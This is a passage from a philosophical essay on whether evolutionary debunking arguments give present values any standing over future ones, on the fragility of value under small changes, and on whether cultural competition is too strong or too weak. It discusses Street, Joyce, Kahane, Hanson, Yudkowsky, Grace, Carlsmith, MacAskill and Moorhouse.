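The families who survived the bad years think it obvious that descendants matter for their own sake, but selection explains their conviction whether or not they are right. Selection can also explain many of an outsider's convictions. If she thinks that children deserve care and friends deserve loyalty, that is probably partly because ancestors who thought so left more descendants. If this kind of history counts against the families' conviction, it seems to count against hers too.

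The symmetry argument turns this thought into a defence of later values:

1. Present values are products of selection.
2. Later people's values will be products of selection too.
3. Values with the same kind of origin have the same standing.
4. Therefore present values have no better standing than later ones, and people today have no special authority to object to them.

### How a cause can undermine a belief

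The symmetry argument relies on what philosophers call debunking arguments. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) gives such an argument two premises, that some process explains why a person holds a belief and that this process does not track the truth. It concludes that the belief is unjustified. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) give an example in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, and in fact it is, but you should stop relying on it until you have checked.

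Probability makes the idea more exact. When we learn that someone holds a belief, the odds that it is true change as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(she believes it, if true) / P(she believes it, if false)

If she chose her belief by flipping a coin, the ratio is 1 and we learn nothing from her belief. The ratio for the late weavers' approval of their own town was 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, so the visitor learned very little from it.

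Explaining what caused a belief does not usually undermine it. Some people have suggested that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Kahane thinks it would be absurd to reject Marx's claims on that ground, since Marx gave reasons for them and a critic has to find flaws in those reasons. The cause matters more when someone has no further reasons to give. A weaver can justify working late by saying that it earns her money, and justify earning money by saying that it buys food. But if someone asks her why an evening of singing is worth having for its own sake, she may only be able to answer that it seems so to her. If whatever made it seem so has no connection with the truth, she has little else to support her belief.

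### Street's dilemma

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) uses evolution to argue against realism, the view that some things are good or right independently of anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after reflection.

Street's first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. A creature that saw an action's danger to its life as a reason to do it would soon die. People nearly everywhere think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that they should return favours. They could have thought that altruism deserves punishment, or that the colour purple is a reason to scream, but hardly anyone does. She thinks selection shaped older tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, rather than finished moral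 judgements, and that these tendencies then influenced the judgements people made once they had language.

A realist has to explain how selection's influence on people's values relates to moral truth. If there is no relation, those values could have matched the truth only by luck, like a boat that wind and tides happen to carry to Bermuda. The realist may reply that people can correct their values by thinking carefully. Street answers that people can test a value only against other values they hold. Selection influenced those too, so both the values being tested and the standards for testing them are contaminated.

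If there is instead a relation, the realist has to claim that our ancestors had more children because they could grasp moral truths. Street thinks a much better explanation is that parents who believed they should look after their children did so, and more of those children survived as a result. This explanation works whether or not the parents were right. It also avoids a mystery, since it is unclear how overlooking a moral truth would harm a creature in the way that overlooking a fire can. And it accounts for beliefs that many people now reject, such as the belief that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of one's own group, which a realist can hardly explain as an insight.

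Street concludes that realism about value is false. She still thinks things can matter, because in her view value comes from the attitudes of creatures that value things.

She adds that the dilemma does not depend on natural selection. Any other cause raises the same problem if it has influenced people's values widely enough and scientists can explain its effects without mentioning moral truth. Schooling, custom and markets may qualify. A realist who worries about the values that selection produced in the Pleistocene therefore has as much reason to worry about those that competition will produce in the next century.

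### Joyce's argument

The philosopher Richard Joyce limits his argument to morality. *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a handout for a university lecture, begins his story with help among relatives. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when

rB > C

where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper, and r measures how closely the two are related. For a full sister r is 1/2, and for a first cousin it is 1/8. If helping costs me one child and gives my relative three, selection favours helping my sister (1.5 is more than 1) but not my cousin (0.375 is less).

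Selection later also favoured helping people outside the family who would return the help, along with hostility to those who took it and gave nothing back. Joyce thinks that a mere desire to help would have been unreliable, because tired or distracted people lose sight of their desires. A belief that one absolutely has to help would work better, so he thinks humans evolved a disposition to believe in moral obligations. The handout then sets out his argument in five steps:

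1. People evolved to make moral judgements because these helped their ancestors reproduce.
2. The judgements would have helped even if they had been false.
3. So people would have evolved to make them even if they had been false.
4. So people evolved to make them regardless of whether they were true.
5. So the judgements are unjustified.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, Joyce's claim that moral beliefs could have helped our ancestors without being true. Arithmetic also helped them, but it did so because it is true. If someone sees three wolves enter a wood and two come out, correctly concluding that one is still inside helps her avoid it.

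He defends the last step with the case of John, who is so paranoid that he would believe Sally was out to get him whatever she did. John's belief has a ratio of 1 in the formula above, so it gives us no reason to think that she is out to get him.

In *Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals* (2013), Joyce later described the most promising argument of this kind as a modest attempt to shift the burden of proof to defenders of moral beliefs, who would then have to show that those beliefs are justified.

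*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* also questions whether natural selection produced morality in the way Street and Joyce suppose. This could weaken the first premise of the symmetry argument, but it would do little to defend our values. As Kahane points out, if our values spread by chance instead of by helping anyone reproduce, their origin is even more like a coin flip.

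### Hanson's two extremes

In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, Hanson reaches a similar problem by asking what people should want in worlds very unlike their own. He observes that people can usually get clear answers from their values in the situations they actually face, but few in very strange ones. To extend their values, they look for simple patterns in their past choices and intuitions, and have to dismiss whatever doesn't fit as an error. They then need a way to tell which of the influences that made them are errors.

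At one extreme, a person could embrace every accident that shaped her, even the phrasing of a question she once answered. At the other, she could see herself as a product of natural selection, both genetic and cultural, whose core aim is to keep winning. She would then treat everything else about herself as a guess about how to win, and drop it if it stopped working. A weaver at this extreme would give up music as soon as it left her with fewer descendants.

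Most people are somewhere in between, keeping some of what selection gave them even when it no longer helps and rejecting the rest. Hanson cannot find a satisfactory principle for deciding what to keep. He also finds it hard to accept every accident, so he leans towards winning, though he admits this may feel awkward and asks readers for other principled options.

The lack of an exact line is a weak reason to choose an extreme. A council can order workshops to close at dusk even though nobody can name the minute at which evening begins. The second extreme also requires drawing lines, because Hanson counts both genes and culture, and these can conflict. A childless music teacher may leave 300 pupils who sing as she taught them, while a farmer leaves nine children who reject everything he believed. To say which of them is winning, Hanson would have to decide how much a pupil counts relative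 to a child, which natural selection doesn't determine.

One of his readers tests the second extreme with a starker version of the weaver's choice between many descendants who don't sing and a few who do. In one future, your only descendants are small, mindless rodents that aliens spread across the galaxy and keep from dying out. In the other, your descendants are intelligent but far fewer and live only on Earth. Most people would choose the intelligent descendants, even though the rodents are far more successful in evolutionary terms.

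Calling people's values guesses about how to win is also misleading, because it suggests that someone was trying to win. *Thou Art Godshatter* asks why humans were not born with a concept of genetic fitness and a wish to promote it. Such creatures would stop eating fatty food once they learned that it no longer helped them. Real humans, as Bostrom noted, hardly care about reproductive success as such. On Minds Almost Meeting, a podcast that Hanson hosts with the philosopher Agnes Callard, Callard doubted that evolution could have goals any more than a hill could. Hanson replied that people do have goals, and that since evolution created people, we should expect their goals to be the sort that evolution would create. This is a sensible way to predict what people want. But people mostly want to feed their children and enjoy their friends, and someone who gave these up for the sake of fitness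 would be taking on a new goal.

The blog post *disentangling our terminal and instrumental values* partly agrees with Hanson. Its writer suspects that people overstate how many things they want for their own sake, since much of what they seek, such as wealth and prestige, gives them power to get other things. The writer therefore tries to be a little more accepting of uploads that preserve a person imperfectly. This is reasonable if what the upload loses was only a means to something else. But the post also mentions sex, which evolved as a means of reproduction and which many people want for its own sake. The evolutionary function of a desire therefore doesn't show why a person wants something now.

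### If values are attitudes

The consequences of the symmetry argument depend on what makes a value correct. On the kind of view Street favours, something is valuable for a person if her own attitudes, wherever they came from, would still support it after she had tested them against each other and against the facts. Kahane points out that a debunking argument works only if there is a truth that beliefs could miss, and on this view there is no such truth beyond the attitudes themselves. The argument therefore gives her no reason to stop caring about what she values, just as learning that you love your brother because you happened to grow up in the same house gives you no reason to love him less.

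Another of Hanson's readers takes this position, accepting that anyone's values are an accident of biology, time and place but seeing nothing inconsistent in applying them to the distant future.

Origins can still matter indirectly. A man may give up his distrust of foreigners after learning that it is left over from ancient fights between tribes. But he does so because he also cares about treating people fairly, and if he didn't, learning this might not change his attitude. Joyce argues that debunking can work even if moral judgements do not state beliefs, so denying that they state beliefs may not avoid the argument.

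On this view, an objector may be unable to say that later values are mistaken. Street imagines two communities that use the word "good" for different things because their attitudes differ. Each is right in its own sense of the word, so neither can accuse the other of a mistake. An ancestor who visits the late-working weavers may be in the same position. If their view of evenings would survive their own reflection, she can't tell them it is wrong, but they can't tell her that hers is wrong either. She can still argue, vote and spend her money to keep the evenings.

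The ancestor would also have to give up the complaint that night work feels dreary, if the weavers enjoy it. Street describes a similar case, in which a patient takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation of his broken leg. She finds it implausible that the sensation itself still gives him a reason to stop it, although he should let the leg heal because he needs to walk. The ancestor can still ask what night work keeps the weavers from doing, and whether they would care about that if they thought it over.

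### If there are independent truths

If moral truths do not depend on attitudes, debunking is a real threat to the values of both generations. Learning that the baobab pill caused your belief gives you no reason to take a second pill that will make you believe baobabs come from Peru. Kahane calls debunking arguments "purely negative" for this reason. An argument that undermines the belief that free evenings are valuable does not support the belief that they are worthless, which may have an equally suspect origin.

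The two generations may well have equal standing, but only because neither one's values are justified. Someone who no longer knows whether free evenings matter also doesn't know whether losing them is acceptable.

Valuing winning is open to the same objection. In Overcoming Bias' *On Evolved Values*, Hanson argues that future selection will favour those who value reproduction, whether it acts on individuals or on whole communities. If so, people in the far future will almost certainly believe that reproduction is valuable, whether or not it is. Their ratio is close to 1, as John's was. A debunking argument therefore counts at least as heavily against Hanson's second extreme as against a love of music.

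Dale and Saad find the same difficulty for people who choose values for AI systems. An engineer who accepted a sweeping debunking argument could not simply give a system her own values. She might tell it to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, but the same argument would apply to her judgement that it should. Letting competition determine the system's values wouldn't help, because she would first have to judge that competition ought to determine them.

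### Whether realists can restore an advantage

One realist reply, which the handout traces to the philosopher Robert Nozick, is that whatever makes moral behaviour useful for reproduction may also make it right. When a family shares food with its neighbours in a famine, the neighbours' children survive. Their survival makes the sharing good, and it also means the neighbours will be there to help when the family's own harvest fails. Selection could then have led people towards true moral beliefs without anyone perceiving a moral truth, just as two clocks can agree because someone set both by the same bell.

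The reply assumes that it is good for children to survive, and selection would have made us believe this whether or not it was true. Philosophers disagree about whether a realist may rely on such an assumption. If nobody may rely on one, nobody can answer the debunker, but it is hard to think of any kind of belief that people could defend without relying on other beliefs of the same kind.

Even if the reply works, it gives the present an advantage only where the link between success and goodness held in the past and will fail later. *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon 2021) cites research suggesting that selection favoured the moral sense chiefly because it promoted cooperation in small tribes. If cooperation is good, the link held fairly well for some of our oldest moral beliefs. But past competition also favoured the slave owner who outgrew his neighbour by giving his workers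 less. Values that spread in a future where people prosper by helping each other would have a better claim to be good than his. The link therefore has to be checked for each environment, past or future.

Another reply is that people reach some moral beliefs by reasoning. According to *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, if people sometimes hold a moral belief because they recognise good reasons for it, biological and social causes alone cannot fully explain that belief, just as they cannot fully explain competent mathematics. *Evolution, naturalism, and the worthwhile* (2011) argues that developed moral traditions can put the evolved moral sense to new uses, much as people read with eyes that evolved long before writing. A belief with a bad origin can also gain support later. Kahane allows that Marx's illness might have driven him to look for good reasons, and that those reasons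 might then have sustained his belief.

Street argues that when people reflect on their values, they rely on other values that evolution also shaped. Reflection can expose factual mistakes and inconsistencies whatever values people start with, but it leads towards an independent truth only if some of those values are roughly right. A realist who accepts that some are can then ask how well each generation corrects its values.

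Suppose we start with even odds on whether free evenings matter. The early closers think they do, and people with their habits of reflection are twice as likely to think so if it is true as if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. The late weavers think evenings don't matter, and their ratio is also 2. If the two groups reached their views independently, the odds stay even. If the late weavers reflect better and have a ratio of 4, the odds become 2 to 4, and the probability that evenings matter falls to a third. If they never reflect and their ratio is 1, it rises to two thirds. Which group came first doesn't affect the calculation.

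However, a visitor could easily overestimate how much a group has reflected. Suppose a hundred weavers debate for a year whether free evenings matter. Sixty conclude that they do and start closing at dusk, while forty conclude that they don't. The sixty lose their customers and leave. A generation later, everyone in town agrees that evenings don't matter and can repeat the arguments that persuaded their parents. The town has a tradition of serious debate, but selection made it unanimous, and most of the original debaters reached the opposite conclusion.

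Our own traditions have passed through such filters too. A sect that reasoned its way to celibacy would have had trouble lasting, however good its arguments were. If Hanson is right that selection on values has been weak since industry made people rich, then people in the past few centuries have been freer to act on their conclusions. That may give some present values an advantage. But weak selection also leaves more room for values to change at random, so anyone who claims this advantage for a particular value needs to show that argument helped it spread.

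### Where the debunking stops

People often use a debunking argument against one belief and assume that it doesn't apply to their own. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene suggests that we may be unmoved by distant children in need only because our ancestors could never have dealt with anyone so far away. He thinks this makes it hard to justify ignoring them. Kahane answers that evolution also explains why we care about children nearby, so we could just as well conclude that we needn't help anyone.

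The philosopher Peter Singer replies that equal concern for everyone must come from reason, because it doesn't help people reproduce and so can't come from selection. Kahane compares this to telling a man who spends his life counting the blades of grass in his backyard that his backyard is nothing special, so he ought to count all the grass in the world. If counting some of the grass is pointless, so is counting all of it. Likewise, if the evolutionary origin of our concern for those close to us undermines it, extending that concern by reasoning doesn't justify it. An egoist can't exempt self-interest from the debunking either, because it has an even plainer evolutionary explanation. Kahane adds that the beliefs that pleasure is good and pain is bad are among the most obvious targets.

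Either side therefore risks undermining its own position when it appeals to evolution. A defender of the em economy might dismiss our love of leisure as a relic of the Pleistocene, then argue that ems enjoy their work and have lives worth living. But if an evolved origin discredits our love of leisure, it also discredits the belief that enjoyment is good. Likewise, an objector who dismisses the ems' contentment because selection produced it would have to dismiss her own for the same reason.

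Kahane sees three possibilities: evolution undermines all, some or none of our beliefs about value. He doubts that the evidence shows it undermines all of them, because values differ too much between and within cultures for evolution to explain every one straightforwardly. Each belief might instead lose support in proportion to how much selection influenced it. But he expects that even this would undermine very many beliefs, including some of the most basic, and he finds it implausible that people could go on debunking isolated views while keeping the rest. Sorting beliefs this way also would not separate present values from future ones, since people in every generation hold some values that selection explains well and others that it explains badly.

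### What the symmetry argument establishes

Because present values also evolved, an objector can't defend free evenings only by saying that their value is obvious. Her descendants may find it just as obvious that evenings are for weaving, and she can't treat her own feeling as insight and theirs as a product of selection. To claim that they are mistaken, she needs further support, such as a reason they could examine or evidence that her side's views went through more correction than theirs.

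Defenders of the change need the same things if they want her to welcome it. They can show that her values have a history, but theirs have one too, and after hearing both she may still care about the evenings. Similarly, two neighbours who disagree about building on the village green have equal standing, and neither has to vote for the other's plan.

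## How much of value survives a small change in values

The fragility of value is the claim that a future guided by slightly different values could lose most of what matters. An ancestor who cares about free evenings may have descendants who don't, but who agree with her about nearly everything else. They love their children, keep their promises and laugh at the same jokes. She might expect the future they build to keep most of what she values, but if the claim is right, she could be badly wrong. Competition could then ruin the future by changing people's values only a little.

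### Yudkowsky's argument

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for this claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something that has inherited human values reliably and in detail.

Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, by which he means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind cares about the feelings that people enjoy, but not about whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third has every human value except valuing conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. He says he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible.

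Yudkowsky argues that most possible minds would not get bored as humans do. He thinks trying new things is useful to any intelligent mind, but only up to a point. A weaver who cares only about sales and expects to make a thousand cloths might test thirty patterns and then repeat the best one 970 times. Humans want novelty for its own sake, even after they have found something good. He regards this as a peculiarity that evolution happened to give us.

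Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy full of beings who look nothing like him and enjoy things he can't imagine. But he thinks such a galaxy will exist only if someone wants variety, consciousness and real discovery enough to bring it about. A mind that wanted only paperclips would not produce it by accident. In his view, people who want to let the future surprise them are still relying on human values, even if they think they have set those values aside.

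### Many parts and small errors

Yudkowsky writes that value "isn't just complicated, it's fragile". Something is complex if it has many parts, and fragile if a small error destroys most of its value. A stew with thirty ingredients is complex, but few people will notice if the cook leaves out the bay leaf. A four-digit padlock combination is much simpler, yet one wrong digit makes it useless.

Yudkowsky says in *In Praise of Boredom* that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would destroy most of the future's expected value. He doesn't claim this of every loss, and he adds that if an alien species had evolved only these few things, we might want to be its friends. This suggests that a future could lose many other human peculiarities and still be worth having.

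How much a loss matters depends on how the components of value combine. Suppose the ancestor judges a world by ten components, such as friendship, music and knowledge, and scores each as a percentage of what she would want.

| How the components combine | Each kept at 90% | One lost, nine intact |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten | 90% | 90% |
| Product of the ten | about 35% | 0% |
| Score of the weakest | 90% | 0% |

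An average suits goods that can replace one another, as when a town sings less but dances more, while a product suits goods that depend on each other for their value. A joke is worth nothing if no conscious being ever hears it, which is why consciousness is Yudkowsky's most persuasive example. The last row represents the view that a world is only as good as its worst feature. Someone who holds this view can agree with Yudkowsky that losing one component completely would leave a world worthless, and still think that small errors in all ten components would reduce its value very little.

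### How hard the successors optimise

People's values affect the world only as far as people can act on them. Suppose a town has 100 spare hours a week and spends ten on each of ten things that its older residents care about, including music. The next generation cares about the other nine but not about music, so it moves a fraction f of music's hours to the other nine in equal shares. The older residents multiply the ten amounts together and count the original arrangement as 100 per cent. The value that remains for them is

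(1 − f)(1 + f/9)⁹

If the young move one of music's ten hours to the other nine activities, 99 per cent of the value to the older residents remains. Moving five hours leaves 81 per cent, nine leaves 24 per cent and all ten leaves nothing. The two generations' values differ by the same amount in each case. The older residents lose little as long as habit, law or stubborn neighbours keep the young from acting fully on their values. If the older residents averaged the hours instead of multiplying them, they would lose nothing, because the other nine activities would gain whatever music lost.

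The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) discusses a more general version of this problem, called extremal Goodhart. Two measures of value may agree about all the ordinary options. But a powerful optimiser, an agent that arranges the world to score as high as possible on its own measure, searches a far larger range of options, where the two measures may no longer agree. The option that scores highest on the slightly wrong measure may then be no better on the right one than an option picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter are dull. Carlsmith points out that this is not a proof, because it doesn't explain when and why the measures stop agreeing. In the town, the measures stop agreeing because hours are scarce and the young regard every hour of music as wasted.

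### Grace's challenge

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, asks how small an error in an AI's values could be and still be fatal. She objects that Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of value, which tells us little about smaller errors. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but AI systems that learn from many photographs almost never leave out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. Likewise, someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learned them from many examples would more probably get each of them slightly wrong. Grace can't think of a slight error that would be a disaster. She asks, for example, whether it would be a disaster if an AI valued satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy.

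This is a good objection to some fears about AI, but it is less reassuring about competition. A learning system is trained to copy the whole face, whereas competition spreads whatever helps people win and can eliminate the rest, as it eliminated art on Alexander's island of rats. Its errors may therefore be more like losing one component entirely than slightly reducing ten.

Drawing a typical face is also easier than finding the most face-like image possible. Researchers who search for the image that a neural network responds to most strongly often get patterns that look like noise to a person. Similarly, a system that imitates our values well in ordinary cases might go wrong when it tries to satisfy them as fully as possible.

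Grace also points out that people's values already differ, and probably still would after any amount of reflection, so "human values" covers a range of possible values. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how her reflection happened to go. Few people think a future chosen by their neighbours would be worthless, so a small difference in values can't always make the future worthless. If our successors' values fall within the human range, Grace argues, we can expect to do no worse than if other humans had determined the long-run future. She admits we might still lose a great deal compared with a future we had chosen ourselves.

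One reply is that neighbours tolerate each other's values partly because nobody has the power to impose their own completely. They share space, depend on each other's work and have limited time. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, whose main author is Grace, describes a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty today. With much more power, the utilitarian might replace people with efficient pleasure-producing systems that have no knowledge of the real world, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might consider the other's future a radical loss. Scarcity can also create conflict between aims that look compatible. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, unless there is too little energy for both projects.

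Carlsmith quotes Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a stretch of track in the San Francisco area and then end on opposite sides of the map. Most of our experience comes from the shared stretch, so we can learn little from it about how far apart the theories end up.

However, this reply also applies to other people, and even to one's future self. Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever, or with having wonderful experiences inside a machine. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would destroy nearly all value if they got their way. Taken far enough, the same reasoning implies that a person can't trust her own future self, since a book or a love affair may change what she cares about. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and he thinks many people would make a far better future than one full of paperclips. People might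 also come to agree if they reflected long enough, but he calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

Someone who objects to her descendants' values because value is fragile therefore has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply equally to her neighbours' values. She could say that her descendants will be more powerful, or that competition will have removed something her neighbours still have. Either reply concedes that a small difference in values isn't enough by itself to support her objection.

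### MacAskill and Moorhouse on narrow targets

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse ask how many of the futures open to humanity would come close to the best. They assume that humanity survives and that nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. They compare each future with a "best feasible" one, which ranks at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future. A future has less than half if getting it for certain would be worse than an even gamble between the best feasible future and extinction.

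They test this on a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace on an unspoilt Earth, or beyond it if they choose. Even this future might be far worse than it could have been. If more happy lives make the world better, a civilisation confined to one solar system forgoes nearly all the value it could have created. Its citizens might own digital minds that are content but could have been much better off. They might fill the world with blissful machines when friendship and knowledge also matter, or make the opposite mistake if only bliss matters. The citizens could approve of what they had done in each of these cases.

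MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that such factors multiply. In their toy model, a future's value is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average value is 2⁻ᴺ, or about 0.03 with five factors. With five factors, a future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures reach half of the 99.9th-percentile value. If the five factors are averaged instead of multiplied, about 69 per cent of futures reach half of the new 99.9th-percentile value.

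The model's result therefore depends mostly on multiplying the factors together. To support this choice, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of people whose lives are going well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. These people's wellbeing may be much closer to that of an average life than an excellent one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue for a narrow target by comparing theories of value. They consider only theories that rank any two prospects, including gambles, and satisfy the usual rules for choosing under uncertainty. This excludes theories on which some futures can't be compared.

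| How value depends on what humanity does | Is the target narrow? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It grows in proportion to resources, without limit | Yes | Humanity must use nearly all reachable resources, and use them in nearly the best way |
| It has a limit for the universe as a whole | Yes | Humanity's part is probably so small that the limit makes no practical difference |
| It has a limit for humanity's part, with good and bad things counted separately | Yes | If one star system in 10²² goes badly, that can cost half the value |
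| It has a limit for humanity's part, with bad things first subtracted from good | No | A large surplus of good things can still come close to the limit |

They find the last kind of theory implausible. Suppose a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel a much larger amount of happiness, making the future no better than extinction. On this theory, adding one pleasant solar system could make that future nearly ideal.

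### Objections to the narrow target

The model's results depend heavily on how many factors there are, and nobody knows how to count them. Counting physical and mental health as two factors instead of one halves the value of the average future in the model, even though nothing in the world has changed. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future would be worth almost nothing compared with the best.

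The factors may not be independent either. A society careful enough to treat digital minds well may also be careful about suffering and freedom. If all five factors always had the same score, about 13 per cent of futures, instead of 1.5 per cent, would reach half the top score. The true figure could lie in between, but there is no data to estimate it from.

Another objection in the same critique is that the model leaves out futures of negative value, since no factor falls below zero. This is a serious gap, because a world full of misery would be worse than an empty one. Letting factors go negative wouldn't fix the model, since the product of two negative factors is positive. Bad futures need a different formula, and including them would lower the model's estimate of the average future's value even further.

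MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that some of the theories in their table have strange consequences. If value grows in proportion to resources, a 0.001 per cent chance of a nearly best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. A reader who finds this absurd may conclude that the theory is wrong.

The most important distinction for judging competition is between falling far short of the best possible future and losing nearly everything. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against assuming that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best would be barren. Our world with all its suffering removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible and still be wonderful. Common-sense utopia is unlike the futures Yudkowsky describes, which are dull or empty.

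A narrow target also gives us no special reason to keep our present values. If most sets of values miss the target, ours probably do too. The weavers' descendants could move away from what their ancestors wanted and still get closer to the best future. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that values might drift into worthlessness, but also that people might preserve the values of the early twenty-first century and miss the progress that longer reflection would have brought. The argument gives people a reason to aim carefully for the best future, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think such an effort might succeed.

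### When the change is gradual

Yudkowsky's examples compare two finished sets of values, but competition usually changes values step by step. Suppose the ancestor's values have ten components, and each generation loses 1 per cent of what remains of each one. After ten generations, each component is still at about 90 per cent, but the product of all ten has fallen to about 37 per cent. After fifty generations, each component is at about 61 per cent and the product is below 1 per cent. If total value were the average of the components instead of their product, about 61 per cent of it would remain.

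Small changes in values add up fastest when they all go in the same direction. After a hundred equal steps in random directions, a population's values will typically be about ten steps from where they started, but after a hundred in the same direction they will be a hundred steps away. Children's random misunderstandings of what their parents cared about resemble the first case, and a market that rewards working late in every generation resembles the second.

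Correction can stop the loss if it is strong enough. Suppose competition lowers the town's concern for free evenings by one point per generation on a 100-point scale. Each generation then makes up a tenth of the total shortfall, perhaps because people read old letters or visit a town that closes early. The shortfall levels off at nine points, because a generation that starts nine points short loses one more and then recovers one. If each generation makes up only a hundredth, the shortfall keeps growing towards 99 points.

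But correction depends on people who still want the thing that is disappearing. While some early closers remain, they can petition the council or teach their neighbours' children to sing. As they leave, the town makes up less of the shortfall in each generation, so the loss speeds up. Yudkowsky similarly argues that once values in general are gone, nothing is left that would want them back. Goldstein and Salib, however, think in *Liberalism Forever* that writers on narrow targets underestimate how well institutions can correct errors.

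Minds descended from humans have a clear advantage over an arbitrary optimiser such as the paperclip mind. An em starts with everything its original cared about, including sympathy and novelty, and it is also conscious from the start if a simulated brain can be conscious. At first, its values fall inside Grace's region of human values. Those values are also connected, so an engineer who tried to remove an em's boredom might damage the curiosity that makes it good at its job.

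This advantage can shrink if the pressure continues. Boredom is an obvious trait to select against, because employers gain from workers who don't mind doing the same task for years. Employers could do this without editing anyone's mind, by copying the humans who are hardest to bore. The result could be the future Bostrom describes, with all work and no fun.

Competition also limits how much power any one agent has, so perhaps no single mind could optimise the whole world for its own slightly wrong values. This helps if the competitors value different things and each keeps something the others neglect. It helps much less if they all face the same pressure, because a thousand households that separately give up music leave as little of it as a ruler's ban would.

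### What evidence could bear on the question

Surveys could test how the parts of a good life combine. If they add, chronic pain should lower a person's wellbeing by the same amount however the rest of her life is going, but if they multiply, it should lower it more when her life is otherwise good. The result would depend on the scale, because a step from two to three on a questionnaire may reflect a smaller change in wellbeing than a step from eight to nine. Asking people which gambles they would accept, as MacAskill and Moorhouse do in defining value, might give a better scale. Even then, the parts of a civilisation might combine differently from the parts of one person's life.

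To test the effect of stronger optimisation, researchers could give an AI system slightly altered versions of a group's values, let it plan a simulated town with more and more freedom, and ask the group to rate the results. A sharp fall in ratings as the system gained freedom would support Carlsmith's worry about extreme options, while a small fall would support Grace's view that getting values nearly right is good enough. It would be especially useful to compare systems that had each value slightly wrong with systems that lacked one value completely.

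Whether reflection would lead people to converge is harder to study. Researchers could ask utilitarians and Christians to describe their ideal futures, let them discuss these for months, and see whether each side finds the other's more acceptable than before. They would have to track who dropped out, since a group can also reach agreement because its dissenters leave.

If Hanson is right that forager attitudes returned in rich countries, values can come back even after being lost for thousands of years, as long as the disposition underlying them survives.

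## Whether too little competition is the greater danger

Bostrom and Alexander fear strong competition because it can remove what people value. In recent years Hanson has come to fear that competition between cultures is too weak. He thinks the values of rich societies are going wrong because cultures that adopt harmful values no longer die out.

### The dream time

Hanson took a first step towards this view in *This is the Dream Time* (2009), which compares the present with the distant past and future. Like Bostrom, he expects population to overtake economic growth eventually, leaving most of our distant descendants near subsistence. Even income that doubled only once a century would grow by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, and our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. People near subsistence have little room for serious mistakes, so he expects their behaviour to suit their circumstances,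 as he thinks ancient hunters' behaviour mostly did.

Between these two long ages, people are rich enough to act on false beliefs and "non-adaptive values" and still live long, happy lives. Hanson also thinks people evolved to spend good times on leisure, charity, morals and patriotism, because few of our ancestors' possessions lasted into bad times but allies and a good reputation did. The whole modern era is a very good time by our ancestors' standards, so he thinks our wealth brings out these wants. A weaver with a full larder may enjoy singing with her neighbours partly because her ancestors needed such friends in a famine, even if she never needs them that way herself.

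In 2009 Hanson expected adaptive behaviour to return, and this did not seem to trouble him. He thought our descendants would be poor but "basically happy", and would tell tragedies about people of our time who foresaw the adaptive ages, were horrified and failed to prevent them. Fifteen years later he thought he had not taken his analysis far enough. He had noticed that cultures were becoming fewer and that selection on them was weakening, but not that they were also changing faster from within. He also had not thought much about how the effects might develop during our own era, or how painful the return to adaptive behaviour might be.

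### How a culture drifts

Hanson uses "cultural drift" to mean change in a culture's values that selection is too weak to keep adaptive. In genetics, drift means change by chance, but the drift Hanson has in mind may carry values a long way in one direction without anyone guiding it.

*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by one of Hanson's interviewers, quotes at length his argument that humans have done well mainly by copying each other, with natural selection acting on what they copied. One person can change some habits alone. A weaver can try a new loom and go back to the old one if it fails, and Hanson thinks this kind of evolution is working well. Other habits, such as marriage customs or what earns respect, depend on a whole group. A weaver who decides to admire mothers of six more than rich merchants does not change what her neighbours admire. Hanson thinks these norms stay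 adaptive when groups with harmful norms shrink or disappear and others replace them.

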